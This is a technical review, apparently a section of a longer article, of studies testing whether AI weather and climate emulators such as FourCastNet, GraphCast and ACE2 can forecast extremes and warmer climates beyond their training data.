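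The researchers measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, since storms with lower pressure have stronger winds. From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they deleted every state with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere within 30° of the equator, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained one otherwise identical model on all the data and another on data missing a random quarter but keeping every strong cyclone. Two more training sets each lacked strong cyclones in one ocean basin.

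The team trained five networks on each of the five sets, with different random starting numbers. Training each of the 25 networks took about a week on four graphics processors. In an article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that such experiments are uncommon because of the cost, and because developers usually use their computing time to improve forecasts.

The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call these Category 5, although ERA5 underestimates the strength of intense storms and there were actually more Category 5 storms in those years. They started each forecast from 51 slightly different states, giving 5,100 forecasts for each training set and starting time.

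The main example is Hurricane Lee of 2023. Its winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. In almost all forecasts from the two twins, the pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the storm weakened at first, then strengthened slowly. Its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, so the error at Lee's peak was more than 20 hPa.

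The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones strengthened the storm for about a day, then its pressure levelled off at around 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the pressure fell below 988 hPa, with the storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, these networks weakened it. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become numerically unstable. The networks extrapolated slightly, from 988 to about 980 hPa, but fell far short of Category 5 intensity.

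These forecasts are false negatives because they predict a moderate storm when a devastating one is coming. The predicted storms are equivalent to Category 3 according to the scientific paper, and to Category 2 according to Sun, who is quoted in the University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* Nothing in the output indicated a problem. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed it either, because these networks were about as accurate as their counterparts on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the Category 5 storms.

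### Strong storms in another ocean

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in mid-latitude storms, but these did not help the emulator with strong tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms have a different source of energy. Their relationship between pressure and wind also differs, because low pressure in the middle latitudes often occurs with light wind, while in the tropics it nearly always comes with strong wind.

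Training on strong tropical cyclones from other regions helped a great deal. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, and the same was true for the North Atlantic. Many of the forecast storms reached pressures well below 970 hPa, and the forecasts for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms were about as good as those of the same network trained on the full data.

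Hassanzadeh called this "an encouraging finding that was not expected" in a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive. Input features such as the terrain implicitly reveal a storm's location, so the networks could have learned that storms in one basin stay weak, which would have fitted the training data perfectly. The team later drew the same conclusion from Dubai's record rainfall of 2024. Researchers call such learning from other regions translocation.

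The researchers removed only the strong Atlantic hurricanes from the training data, not all of them, as the University of Chicago's article says. Learning across basins is therefore less dramatic than it can sound, because the networks could still learn from weak Atlantic storms and needed only to combine them with the later development of Pacific storms.

The forecasts were also worse than those of the twin trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training data contained fewer intense storms. That is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounts for about half of the strong storms, but less convincing for the North Atlantic, which accounts for only about 9% of the deleted states. The networks may have learned some features of Atlantic storms as specific to the Atlantic.

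### Explanations with experimental support

Neither the size of the training set nor an unlucky training run explains FourCastNet's failure. Deleting a random quarter of the data did little harm, and the result held across five networks.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts were physically consistent. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds in a tropical cyclone nearly satisfy the gradient-wind balance,

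$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

where $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the wind around it, $g$ gravity and $f$ the strength of the Coriolis effect. ERA5's storms satisfied it. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the fully trained networks violated it about as badly as forecasts from those without strong cyclones. Yet the fully trained networks predicted Category 5 storms fairly well, so a lack of balance can't explain the difference. Building the balance into an emulator might still help it to extrapolate, but nobody has tested this for FourCastNet.

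The best-supported explanation for success on untrained tasks is the variety of local states in the training data. FourCastNet failed to forecast strong tropical cyclones when its training data contained none, but did much better when the data included some from another basin. Pershin and colleagues found that performance similarly depended on how close the training data came to laminar flow.

This also explains much of the contrast with Shokar and colleagues' results. They deleted arrangements and transitions but left many individual kinks, from which an emulator could learn how kinks behave. Sun and colleagues deleted a range of magnitudes. If normal tropical pressure is about 1,010 hPa, the deepest tropical low left in the training data was 22 hPa below normal, and Lee was about 50 hPa below.

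The start-up test seems to be an exception only because its fluctuations were far smaller than any in training. A nearly flat state still lies in the middle of the training data, because $u$ is positive about as often as it is negative and the average of many chaotic states is therefore close to zero everywhere. A Category 5 storm lies beyond the edge of the training data, so a closer parallel to the cyclone experiment would be to delete the steepest kinks, which Shokar and colleagues did not try.

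A deletion experiment with rainfall had a more encouraging result. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that takes the first six hours of a storm's rainfall and generates possible continuations. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from training and generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity, and this share did not fall systematically for more severe storms. However, the developers set StormGen to produce extreme storms, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme. They also chose which storms to withhold by their combination of duration and intensity, so the training data may still have contained storms that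 were equally long or equally intense.

### Differences that nobody has tested

The two studies also differed in their variables, grids and loss functions, which may matter, but neither study varied them. These differences cannot explain FourCastNet's failure on their own, because the version trained on the full data kept all three the same and predicted strong storms. Each could still have made extrapolation harder.

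One difference is how completely the input describes the system. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, $u$ at one moment fully determines $u$ at the next. FourCastNet's 20 variables describe the atmosphere only partly, and they leave out the temperature of the ocean below the surface, which affects how much heat a cyclone can draw on. The same input may then have several possible continuations, and the training data determine which ones the network treats as likely. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' work on the butterfly effect showed that leaving out fast variables changes the dynamics a network learns, but it did not test networks on unseen events.

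The resolution of the training data may also limit the forecasts. ERA5's grid points are up to 28 km apart, which blurs the core of a cyclone. *FourCastNet* (2022), the paper that introduced the emulator, predicted that finer training data would improve its hurricane forecasts. But more accurate data alone may not be enough. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer emulators on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational versions had been trained further on the European Centre's operational data, but the range of storm intensities in their forecasts stayed close to ERA5's.

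The loss function is the third. The emulators in both studies learn from errors averaged over the whole domain. Kinks fill the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky line, but a cyclone core of radius 200 km covers only about one part in 4,000 of the Earth's surface. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) argues that a global loss is unsuited to such isolated extremes and suggests adding a term for cyclone intensity. As Sun and colleagues point out, giving rare events more weight can't help with events that are absent from the data. But it might teach a network more about the cores of weak cyclones, and so about how they could strengthen.

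Sun and colleagues expect other emulators to have the same difficulty because those emulators learn in much the same way, but the team retrained only FourCastNet. *Beyond the record* (2026) uses forecasts of record-breaking weather to dispute the broader claim that weather emulators generally fail beyond historical extremes.

*Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* (Hassanzadeh, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that emulators could forecast gray swans accurately after being retrained on just a few very rare events. As few as five were enough, according to the press release. Hassanzadeh's team generated the events with a physics-based model, using an emulator to guide it towards the simulations most likely to become extreme. The main obstacle for these emulators seems to have been a lack of examples rather than an inability to represent such events.

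## Forecasts of real events and uses without precedent

Two emulators forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of April 2024 about eight days ahead. A much larger study found that emulators forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind around the world less accurately than a physics-based model does. These results are compatible, but the most obvious explanation for the difference is incomplete.

### The Dubai storm

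Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, tested GraphCast, FuXi and AIFS, the European Centre's emulator. They measured the storm by ERA5's average rainfall over a 100 km-wide square around Dubai. The highest 12-hour value for this square in the training data was 33 mm. The team estimated, with great uncertainty, that such a storm would occur about once in 154 years, according to Khaberni's *قبل وقوعها بـ8 أيام.. الذكاء الاصطناعي توقع أمطار دبي الاستثنائية*, a news report on the study's publication in *Science Advances* in October 2026.

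| Source of the rainfall figure | Forecast made | Peak rainfall in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | – | 60 mm |
| GraphCast | 5 days ahead | over 50 mm |
| GraphCast | 8 days ahead | over 40 mm |
| AIFS | 5 days ahead | over 50 mm |
| FuXi | 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi | 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

Five days ahead, all three emulators correctly predicted the storm's location and predicted its timing to within about 12 hours. GraphCast underestimated total three-day rainfall by about 10%, and AIFS by about 15%.

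These comparisons use ERA5 as the truth, which is the right choice for finding out what the emulators learned from ERA5 but less useful for judging flood warnings. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report that Dubai Airport had 144 mm of rain and that the wettest station in the country recorded 259.5 mm in 24 hours. An average over a wide grid square is always lower than such local peaks, and ERA5's coarse grid blurs heavy rain further.

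The European Centre's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately. Sun and colleagues mention this but don't compare its forecast with the emulators', so their study doesn't show that the emulators did better.

Five days before the storm, the weather map showed nothing extreme. A trough of low pressure extended over the northern Arabian Peninsula, and light rain was falling over Iran. The trough developed into a separate low over the Persian Gulf, and southerly winds carried moist air towards Dubai. Pressure, wind and humidity each stayed within the range of the region's training data. But such strong southerly winds had never coincided with such moist air, so the northward transport of moisture was unprecedented for the region.

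### Learning from storms elsewhere

An emulator might forecast such a storm by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai, or by using what it learned from equally strong storms in other regions, which is called translocation. The experiment that removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data had already shown translocation between ocean basins. Retraining GraphCast from scratch on edited data would have taken too much computation, so Sun and colleagues looked for less direct evidence.

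The researchers first searched the training data for precedents for the Dubai storm. They used a tracking program to identify cyclones between 20°N and 50°N and excluded any that came within 500 km of a tropical cyclone. They kept storms from November to April that produced more than 60 mm of rain in 12 hours somewhere within 1,500 km of the centre. Many storms qualified, and the wettest produced 126 mm. The average pattern of winds and pressure across these storms closely resembled that of the Dubai storm, and some transported as much moisture. GraphCast therefore could have learned from storms in other regions, though these similarities alone don't show that it did.

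The researchers also measured how strongly the forecast for Dubai depends on conditions elsewhere. They computed the derivative

$$\frac{\partial P_{\text{Dubai}}}{\partial X(y,t)}$$

where $P_{\text{Dubai}}$ is the rainfall that the emulator predicts six hours ahead at the wettest grid point near Dubai, and $X(y,t)$ is an input variable at location $y$. The area where this derivative is appreciable is the emulator's effective receptive field. GraphCast's was strongest near Dubai but extended around the globe, while AIFS's formed a broad band of latitudes. Some of this dependence cannot be physical, since even sound travels only about 6,500 km in six hours.

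Sun and colleagues suggest that these wide receptive fields could have helped the emulators learn from distant storms, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove translocation. The evidence is weak because the derivative shows which places affect Dubai's forecast on a given day, whereas translocation concerns which storms shaped the network during training. The researchers also note that GraphCast shares weights between regions. The emulator of the heated rod similarly shared weights between points, and weight sharing seems a simpler explanation.

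Their most direct evidence comes from training GraphCast further on altered data. In ERA5 data for 2008–2017, they capped the rainfall of storms like Dubai's at 30 mm in 12 hours outside a 5° square around the city. After this training, GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 storm fell from over 50 mm to just above 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressures well, and its global accuracy on 72 other dates in 2024 barely changed.

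The researchers argue that if GraphCast had extrapolated from storms near Dubai, changing the data elsewhere should have made no difference. The experiment does show that GraphCast uses what it learns about rainfall in other regions to forecast rain in Dubai. But because the researchers capped the rainfall instead of deleting the storms, the altered data contained powerful storms that never produced more than 30 mm, and the extra training taught GraphCast a false limit. A network with shared weights would probably apply that limit to Dubai regardless of how it had made its original forecast. Deleting the storms, as in the FourCastNet experiment, would have been a better test of whether GraphCast could extrapolate without them.

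### Heavier storms and smoother forecasts

Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest mid-latitude storms of 2020–2023, which were outside GraphCast's training data. Each produced 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, less than the 126 mm maximum in the training data. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm. For a storm over Florida in December 2023, it forecast close to 60 mm, compared with 90 mm in ERA5.

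The researchers conclude that extrapolation is not a viable explanation for the Dubai forecast, since GraphCast has trouble even with storms weaker than some it was trained on. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, and they accept that other errors might be hiding some ability to extrapolate. The five storms also make the Dubai success look less remarkable. GraphCast forecast at most about 60 mm for much wetter storms, and Dubai's 60 mm was near the top of that range. The comparison is rough, because Dubai's figure is an average over a wide square and the others are local peaks, but the Dubai forecast seems to have required an amount of rain that GraphCast already produced for strong storms elsewhere.

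Part of the shortfall for the wettest storms comes from smoothing. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, a tendency called spectral bias, and a squared-error loss makes this worse. If an emulator forecasts a narrow band of rain 50 km from its true position, the loss penalises it both for rain that didn't fall and for rain that it missed, so a broad, weak band can score better. Long training rollouts add to the smoothing, because fine detail becomes unpredictable after a few days and the forecast with the lowest expected error leaves it out.

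FuXi's two Dubai forecasts help distinguish the effect of smoothing from the effect of rarity. FuXi predicted 44 mm one day ahead but only about 25 mm five days ahead. The storm was equally rare in the training data for both forecasts, so rarity can't be the main reason the five-day forecast was low. Sun and colleagues attribute FuXi's stronger smoothing to its architecture and to training that favours low errors at long range. One of its networks was trained on rollouts of up to 13 days, compared with 3 days for GraphCast. However, FuXi uses a separate network for the first five days, so those long rollouts don't directly explain its Dubai forecasts.

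The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth publicised the study under the headline *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events by Learning from Other Regions*. The phrase "by Learning from Other Regions" is an essential qualification. Khaberni reports that Y. Qiang Sun, the lead author, also stressed that the results do not mean AI can forecast every unprecedented extreme.

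### Records around the world

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on every land record in a whole year. For heat, the existing record at a grid point $s$ in calendar month $m$ is

$$r_{s,m}=\max_{t\in T_{\text{train}},\;t\in m}x_{s,t}$$

where $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature near the ground and $T_{\text{train}}$ covers the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. A later temperature breaks the record if it exceeds $r_{s,m}$, and the difference between them is the margin. The definitions for cold and wind are analogous.

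In 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside the Antarctic region. The data covered 244,450 grid points at two times of day, so about one temperature in 1,100 was a heat record. The number of independent events is much smaller, because a single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points over several days.

The physics-based model was HRES, the European Centre forecast that served as GraphCast's baseline. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three emulators predicted wind more accurately at nearly all of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three emulators at almost every forecast length. Its advantage was largest in short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The results for GraphCast and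 Pangu-Weather in 2018 were similar.

The emulators mostly erred toward ordinary weather, with forecasts that were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. In forecasts two days ahead, the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. If an emulator never predicted a temperature above the old record, its error would be at least as large as the margin, and each further degree of heat would add a degree of error. Zhang and colleagues say the emulators behave as though they had a soft cap of this kind. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. The preprint *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) had described HRES's error as nearly constant for heat records as well.

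The emulators also predicted too few records, and raising all their forecasts would not make them as good as HRES at warning of records. Zhang and colleagues tested the equivalent of such a correction for heat and wind records by raising or lowering each forecast by up to 1.5 times the usual variation in forecasts for that place and month. They then calculated precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. HRES had higher precision than the emulators at any given recall.

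### Whether the comparison is fair

A test restricted to extreme events can favour a model that exaggerates extremes, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. To avoid it, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate.

The main comparison scored the emulators against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own starting analyses, which were slightly less extreme for the heat and cold records that ERA5 identified. This may have given HRES a slight advantage. But HRES also did better than operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when the researchers scored all three against HRES's analyses. GraphCast did worse than HRES for 2020 even though its additional training data, from 2016 to 2021, included that year.

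Smoothing can explain why the emulators predicted too few records, but it does not explain their larger errors well. Training on squared error pushes an emulator toward predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If it estimated this average correctly, its squared error on record-breaking days would still be lower than that of a single simulated outcome based on the same information, because a single outcome adds its own random deviations. HRES gives a single outcome, so the emulators should have had smaller errors. Smoothing is also weakest in short forecasts, where the emulators did worst relative to HRES.

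Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to physics. HRES solves equations that still hold in unprecedented conditions, while the emulators, in their view, essentially interpolate between past weather patterns. The results support treating these emulators as less reliable for record-breaking weather. They don't establish that the emulators only interpolate, which would be hard to reconcile with Pangu-Weather's response to an unbalanced low.

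### Why one storm can be forecast well

Precedents in other regions help to explain the Dubai forecast, but they can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because Zhang and colleagues also defined records locally. A record May temperature at one point in Siberia may be ordinary for July, or for a place further south. Many of the records that the emulators underestimated must therefore have had equally extreme precedents elsewhere.

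A useful precedent probably has to involve a similar process as well as a similar value. The FourCastNet experiment is consistent with this, since deep mid-latitude lows did not help the emulator predict strong tropical cyclones. The Dubai storm was a common type of storm in an unusual place. Temperature near the ground depends heavily on local soil, terrain and season, so a hot day elsewhere may be a poorer guide. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether emulators do better on record-breaking events that have close analogues in the training data.

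The contrast is also smaller than it looks. Dubai's rainfall exceeded the old local maximum by 27 mm, and GraphCast's five-day forecast exceeded it by at least 17 mm. GraphCast is therefore not strictly capped at the local maximum, but its forecast was still too low, as its forecasts of the records usually were. FuXi's five-day forecast stayed below the old maximum. The two studies also measured different variables. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because they considered it too unreliable in ERA5.

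The remaining difference is how the researchers chose their cases. The Dubai storm drew attention because it was so unusual and destructive, with five reported deaths and about $3 billion in insured losses. Among roughly 250,000 record values in a single year, some will have good forecasts even if the average forecast is poor. There is no sign that Sun and colleagues chose Dubai for its good forecast, and they credit the economist Michael Kremer with suggesting it. But one case can show only that such a success is possible. The European Centre's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, which suggests that this storm may have been more predictable than most.

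### Newer models and forecasts of probabilities

The emulators in the records study each give a single forecast. Newer emulators produce many possible forecasts, which can be used to estimate probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer emulators to have similar difficulty with records because they are trained on the same historical ERA5 data.

Two preprints from October 2026 dispute this. *Beyond the record* bases its case on probabilistic forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) makes a stronger claim, though only for heat, and uses data from Google's WeatherNext 2. If these results are confirmed, the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found may be limited to certain emulators or to single forecasts, and not a consequence of learning from past weather. The question is still open, and Beucler and colleagues,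 also in October 2026, still list unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation.

An emulator's probabilistic forecast can score well even if its central prediction does not go beyond the old extreme. For example, a forecast that gives a 20% chance of a record can be very useful if records are normally far rarer, even though the most likely outcome is still no record.

Some of the newer models are already in operational use. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of its combined forecasts of hurricane tracks and intensity. A DeepMind paper found that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier two-day ones. A week before Hurricane Isaias formed, the model also forecast that it could. A DeepMind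 researcher said the company uses the same model for everyday weather.

These results show that an emulator built for general forecasting can be useful for predicting hurricanes. But an average gain is weak evidence of skill on unprecedented storms, because most storms in the average resemble earlier ones. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center said that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists still compare and combine them.

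### Driving a rainfall model

Researchers have also used emulators for tasks they were not trained on. Pangu-Weather does not predict rainfall, but its forecasts of wind, temperature and humidity can supply the conditions at the edges of a regional simulation that does. Messori and colleagues describe a test of this on the July 2023 floods in North China, using the regional simulator WRF, which normally takes its edge conditions from a physics-based global forecast such as the American GFS. With GFS, WRF could usefully predict up to 3 days ahead where more than 400 mm of rain would fall, and with Pangu-Weather up to 8.5 days ahead.

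An emulator with no rainfall output thus greatly improved a forecast of extreme rainfall, at least for this one event. The altered version of GraphCast predicted the winds and pressures of the Dubai storm well but not its rainfall. For some extremes, it may therefore be better to predict the large-scale weather with an emulator and the rain with a simulator.

### From six hours to a season

Predicting a whole season is a bigger change of use. Kent and colleagues (2025) used ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, for seasonal prediction. ACE2 learned to predict the atmosphere in six-hour steps, so a three-month forecast takes about 360 steps. A seasonal forecast aims to predict whether a season will be, for example, unusually mild or stormy, because nobody can predict the weather on a particular day that far ahead. It relies on slowly changing influences such as ocean temperatures.

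Training on six-hour steps only weakly penalizes an emulator for representing these influences inaccurately. An unusually warm patch of ocean changes the next six hours of weather only slightly, so an emulator could underestimate its effect with almost no increase in the loss. Over hundreds of steps, the same error could spoil the forecast. Good seasonal forecasts from such an emulator would therefore be evidence that it had learned more about the atmosphere than its training directly required.

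The source of an emulator's inputs also matters when judging its skill. Beucler and colleagues report that data-driven models have begun to rival physics-based ones at forecasting about a month ahead, but note that many forecasts beyond two weeks use physics-based forecasts as inputs. Some of the skill of those forecasts therefore comes from the physics-based model.

Zhang and colleagues also cite seasonal AI forecasts that performed poorly when the North Atlantic Oscillation took values outside the training distribution. The oscillation is a seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores that strongly affects European winters. The emulators have similar trouble with local records, although here the unusual value describes a large-scale weather pattern. This result does not show how well such a model predicts more ordinary seasons.

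## Climates warmer than any in the training data

A record-breaking heatwave takes a few variables beyond their local range for several days. In a warmer climate, air and sea temperatures, humidity and the heights of pressure surfaces all shift at once, everywhere, and stay shifted. An emulator that simulates decades of such a climate never returns to conditions like those in its training data, and most emulators have to compute each step from their own earlier output.

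Nobody has observed a world 2 or 4 °C warmer than today's, so researchers check an emulator's results against physics-based climate models and physical arguments. Some conclusions from these are firm enough to use as a test. If the oceans warm, for example, the air above them should warm by about the same amount and the land by more, partly because dry ground has less water to evaporate and so loses less heat that way. Physics-based models disagree about other questions, such as how clouds will change, so an emulator that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong.

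### Short forecasts and warm patches of ocean

Rackow and colleagues found that weather emulators could make skilful short forecasts from simulated weather for the pre-industrial period and for 2049. The rules the emulators learned for how weather changes from one day to the next therefore seem to work well enough in a colder or warmer world. But the starting states for 2049 came from a physics-based model and already included the extra warmth. An emulator used for climate projection has to produce that warmth itself, in response to a change in the oceans or in greenhouse gases.

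Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, tested such a response in ACE2, the emulator that Kent and colleagues used for seasonal prediction. They looked at the Earth's energy budget,

$$N = F + R$$

where $N$ is the net energy that the planet gains at the top of the atmosphere, $F$ is the push from greenhouse gases and other outside influences, and $R$ is the change in radiation that results from surface warming. Satellites measure $N$, but nobody can measure $R$ separately. It matters because it determines how far the planet must warm before its energy budget balances again. In a simulation where only the ocean temperature changes, $F$ is zero and any change in radiation is $R$.

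The researchers first ran ACE2 for 20 years with the same seasonal cycle of ocean temperatures every year. They then divided the world's oceans into 109 overlapping patches and warmed one patch at a time, by 2 °C at its centre and less towards its edges. Each of these runs lasted 12 years, and they averaged the radiation over the last ten. Repeating the patch runs with cooling instead of warming brought their total to 2,616 simulated years, which take ACE2 a few days and most physics-based models a few weeks. The researchers used the runs to map how much global radiation changes for each degree of warming at each point.

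Theory predicts that warming the eastern and western Pacific has opposite effects on the planet's energy balance. Warming the sea off South America breaks up the low clouds there, so the planet reflects less sunlight and gains energy. Warming the western Pacific heats the upper air over a much wider area, including above those low clouds. This makes the air more stable and the clouds more extensive, so the planet loses energy. ACE2's map showed this contrast and broadly resembled the average map from five physics-based models, although its local responses were weaker. Van Loon and colleagues point out that the true map is unknown, so the weaker responses are not necessarily errors.

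They ran the same experiment on two older versions trained on physics-based simulations in which the ocean repeated the same seasonal cycle every year. The patches were a severe test for these versions, because the sea temperature in large parts of the tropics varies by less than 2 °C over the year. One version, ACE-EAM, still reproduced the general pattern. The other, ACE-FV3, produced a noisy map with the wrong sign in the subtropical eastern Pacific, and extending its runs to 30 years did not help. These errors may arise because the simulator that supplied its training data does not balance its energy budget.

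### A good map with a bad total

A map of local responses also gives an estimate for any pattern of ocean warming:

$$R \approx \sum_j a_j\, g_j\, T_j$$

where $g_j$ is the value of the map at point $j$, $a_j$ is that point's share of the ice-free ocean, and $T_j$ is how much warmer than normal the sea is there. Van Loon and colleagues put in the observed ocean temperatures since 1870. As the oceans warmed, $R$ should have become more negative, because a warmer planet radiates more energy to space. The estimate from ACE2's map shows no such decline.

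The map can look good despite this failure because the sum adds positive and negative regions that partly cancel. If the negative regions are slightly too weak, the sum can be wrong even when every local sign is right. For a uniform warming of 1 °C, the sum is the average of the map, so patch experiments with correct signs do not guarantee a correct response when the whole ocean warms.

The method is partly to blame. The estimate looked more realistic when the researchers used only patches warmed by 4 °C, and even for physics-based models, warm patches mostly imply a decline in $R$ while cool patches mostly imply a rise. ACE-FV3's estimate resembled those of the physics-based models despite its poor map, probably because its errors cancelled. But ACE2 also failed a more direct test, in which it was given the real history of ocean temperatures and did not reproduce the yearly changes in radiation,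 even for 1940–1995, which were in its training data. ERA5 lacks the observed trend in the Earth's energy imbalance, and nothing in ACE2 makes it conserve energy. Van Loon and colleagues suspect that an emulator must conserve energy to predict climate accurately.

### The AIMIP protocol

Results from several emulators are needed to show whether the problem is general. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the AI Model Intercomparison Project, which gave many emulators the same test. Six groups submitted eight models, which had to be trained only on ERA5 data for 1979–2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere continuously from October 1978 to December 2024, using monthly ocean temperatures and sea ice supplied by the organisers. The groups ran each model five times to show how much the results vary by chance. The last ten years, 2015–2024, were the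 test period.

The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises so steadily that a network can use it as a clock and learn, for example, that a major El Niño occurs when the concentration reaches a certain value. The models could still learn some effects of greenhouse warming indirectly, since the oceans warmed over the same period.

Another set of runs repeated the simulation with the whole ocean surface 2 °C or 4 °C warmer. Modellers have long run this experiment with physics-based models, and Henn and colleagues compared the emulators with one of these, GFDL-CM4, which had results for the 4 °C case.

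In the familiar climate, most of the emulators had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, and they reproduced the worldwide effects of El Niño slightly better. The comparison favours them, because they were trained on ERA5, which was also the standard for judging accuracy, while nobody had tuned GFDL-CM4 to match it. The emulators' day-to-day variation was also too small for most variables other than rainfall, typically by 2–10%.

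### Ten recent years and two warmer oceans

The emulators differed more in the test period, which was warmer than the training period. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) calculated each model's average temperature error over land, where the supplied ocean temperatures don't largely determine the temperature. The table lists these errors alongside the responses to warmer oceans that Henn and colleagues describe. It leaves out the coarser of two NeuralGCM versions, which share the same underlying simulation.

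| Model | How it produces a simulation | Land error, 1979–2014 | Land error, 2015–2024 | Response to oceans 2 and 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Equations for large-scale motion, network for the rest | +0.07 °C | −0.08 °C | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Network, six-hour steps | −0.19 °C | −0.40 °C | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
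| ArchesWeather | Network, daily averages | +0.14 °C | −0.07 °C | General warming, nothing extra over land |
| ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather plus random sampling | +0.16 °C | −0.18 °C | General warming, nothing extra over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Network, six-hour steps | +0.09 °C | −0.60 °C | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | Network, separate snapshots | +0.09 °C | −0.65 °C | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |
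| MD-1.5 | Network, monthly steps | −0.47 °C | −1.15 °C | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |

Every model became colder relative to ERA5 in the test period, so all of them missed some of the recent warming over land. The shift was about 0.7 °C for ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5, and between 0.15 and 0.34 °C for the others. Only these first three models also cooled the continents when the oceans warmed. If the two results were unrelated, the same three of the seven models would appear in both by chance 1 time in 35, though the evidence is a little weaker than that because the two ArchesWeather models are very similar. An ordinary test on the most recent decade therefore gave some warning of this failure, whereas ordinary tests gave no warning of the failure of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones.

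Cooling over land is a serious error, since no plausible physics makes the continents colder when every ocean is 4 °C warmer. Agreement on rainfall was somewhat better, with most models producing more rain in the tropical belts where winds converge, as GFDL-CM4 does. Henn and colleagues had warned in the protocol that large errors were likely in these runs, and they note that a poor result need not make a model less useful for the recent climate.

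One possible cause is the way developers fill in ocean temperatures over land. Most of these networks need an ocean temperature at every grid point, including those on land. cBottle uses a constant 290 K there, and ArchesWeather and MD-1.5 use average values. These values stayed the same in the warm runs, so the networks received an unusual combination of hot seas and unchanged values inland. But ACE2.1-ERA5 needs no filling and still cooled the land, while the ArchesWeather models use filled values and did not cool it. Henn and colleagues conclude that the filling method doesn't necessarily explain the differences.

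Some of DLESyM's warming over land may come directly from its input, which may explain its success. DLESyM fills in sea surface temperatures over the continents by interpolating between the oceans on either side, and its warming experiment raised these filled values along with the sea. The network also receives a map of land and sea, which makes it more likely to ignore the filled values but does not force it to. NeuralGCM-HRD, which has built-in physics, is therefore the clearest success.

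### Trends that were in the training data

ACE2.1-ERA5's difficulty with recent warming is surprising because ACE2 reproduced that warming in a similar experiment. Henn and colleagues think this is probably because ACE2 receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input and ACE2.1-ERA5 does not. If so, ACE2's realistic warming came partly from an input that rose along with the temperature, and one can't tell from the historical record whether the network learned a physical effect of carbon dioxide or only the correlation.

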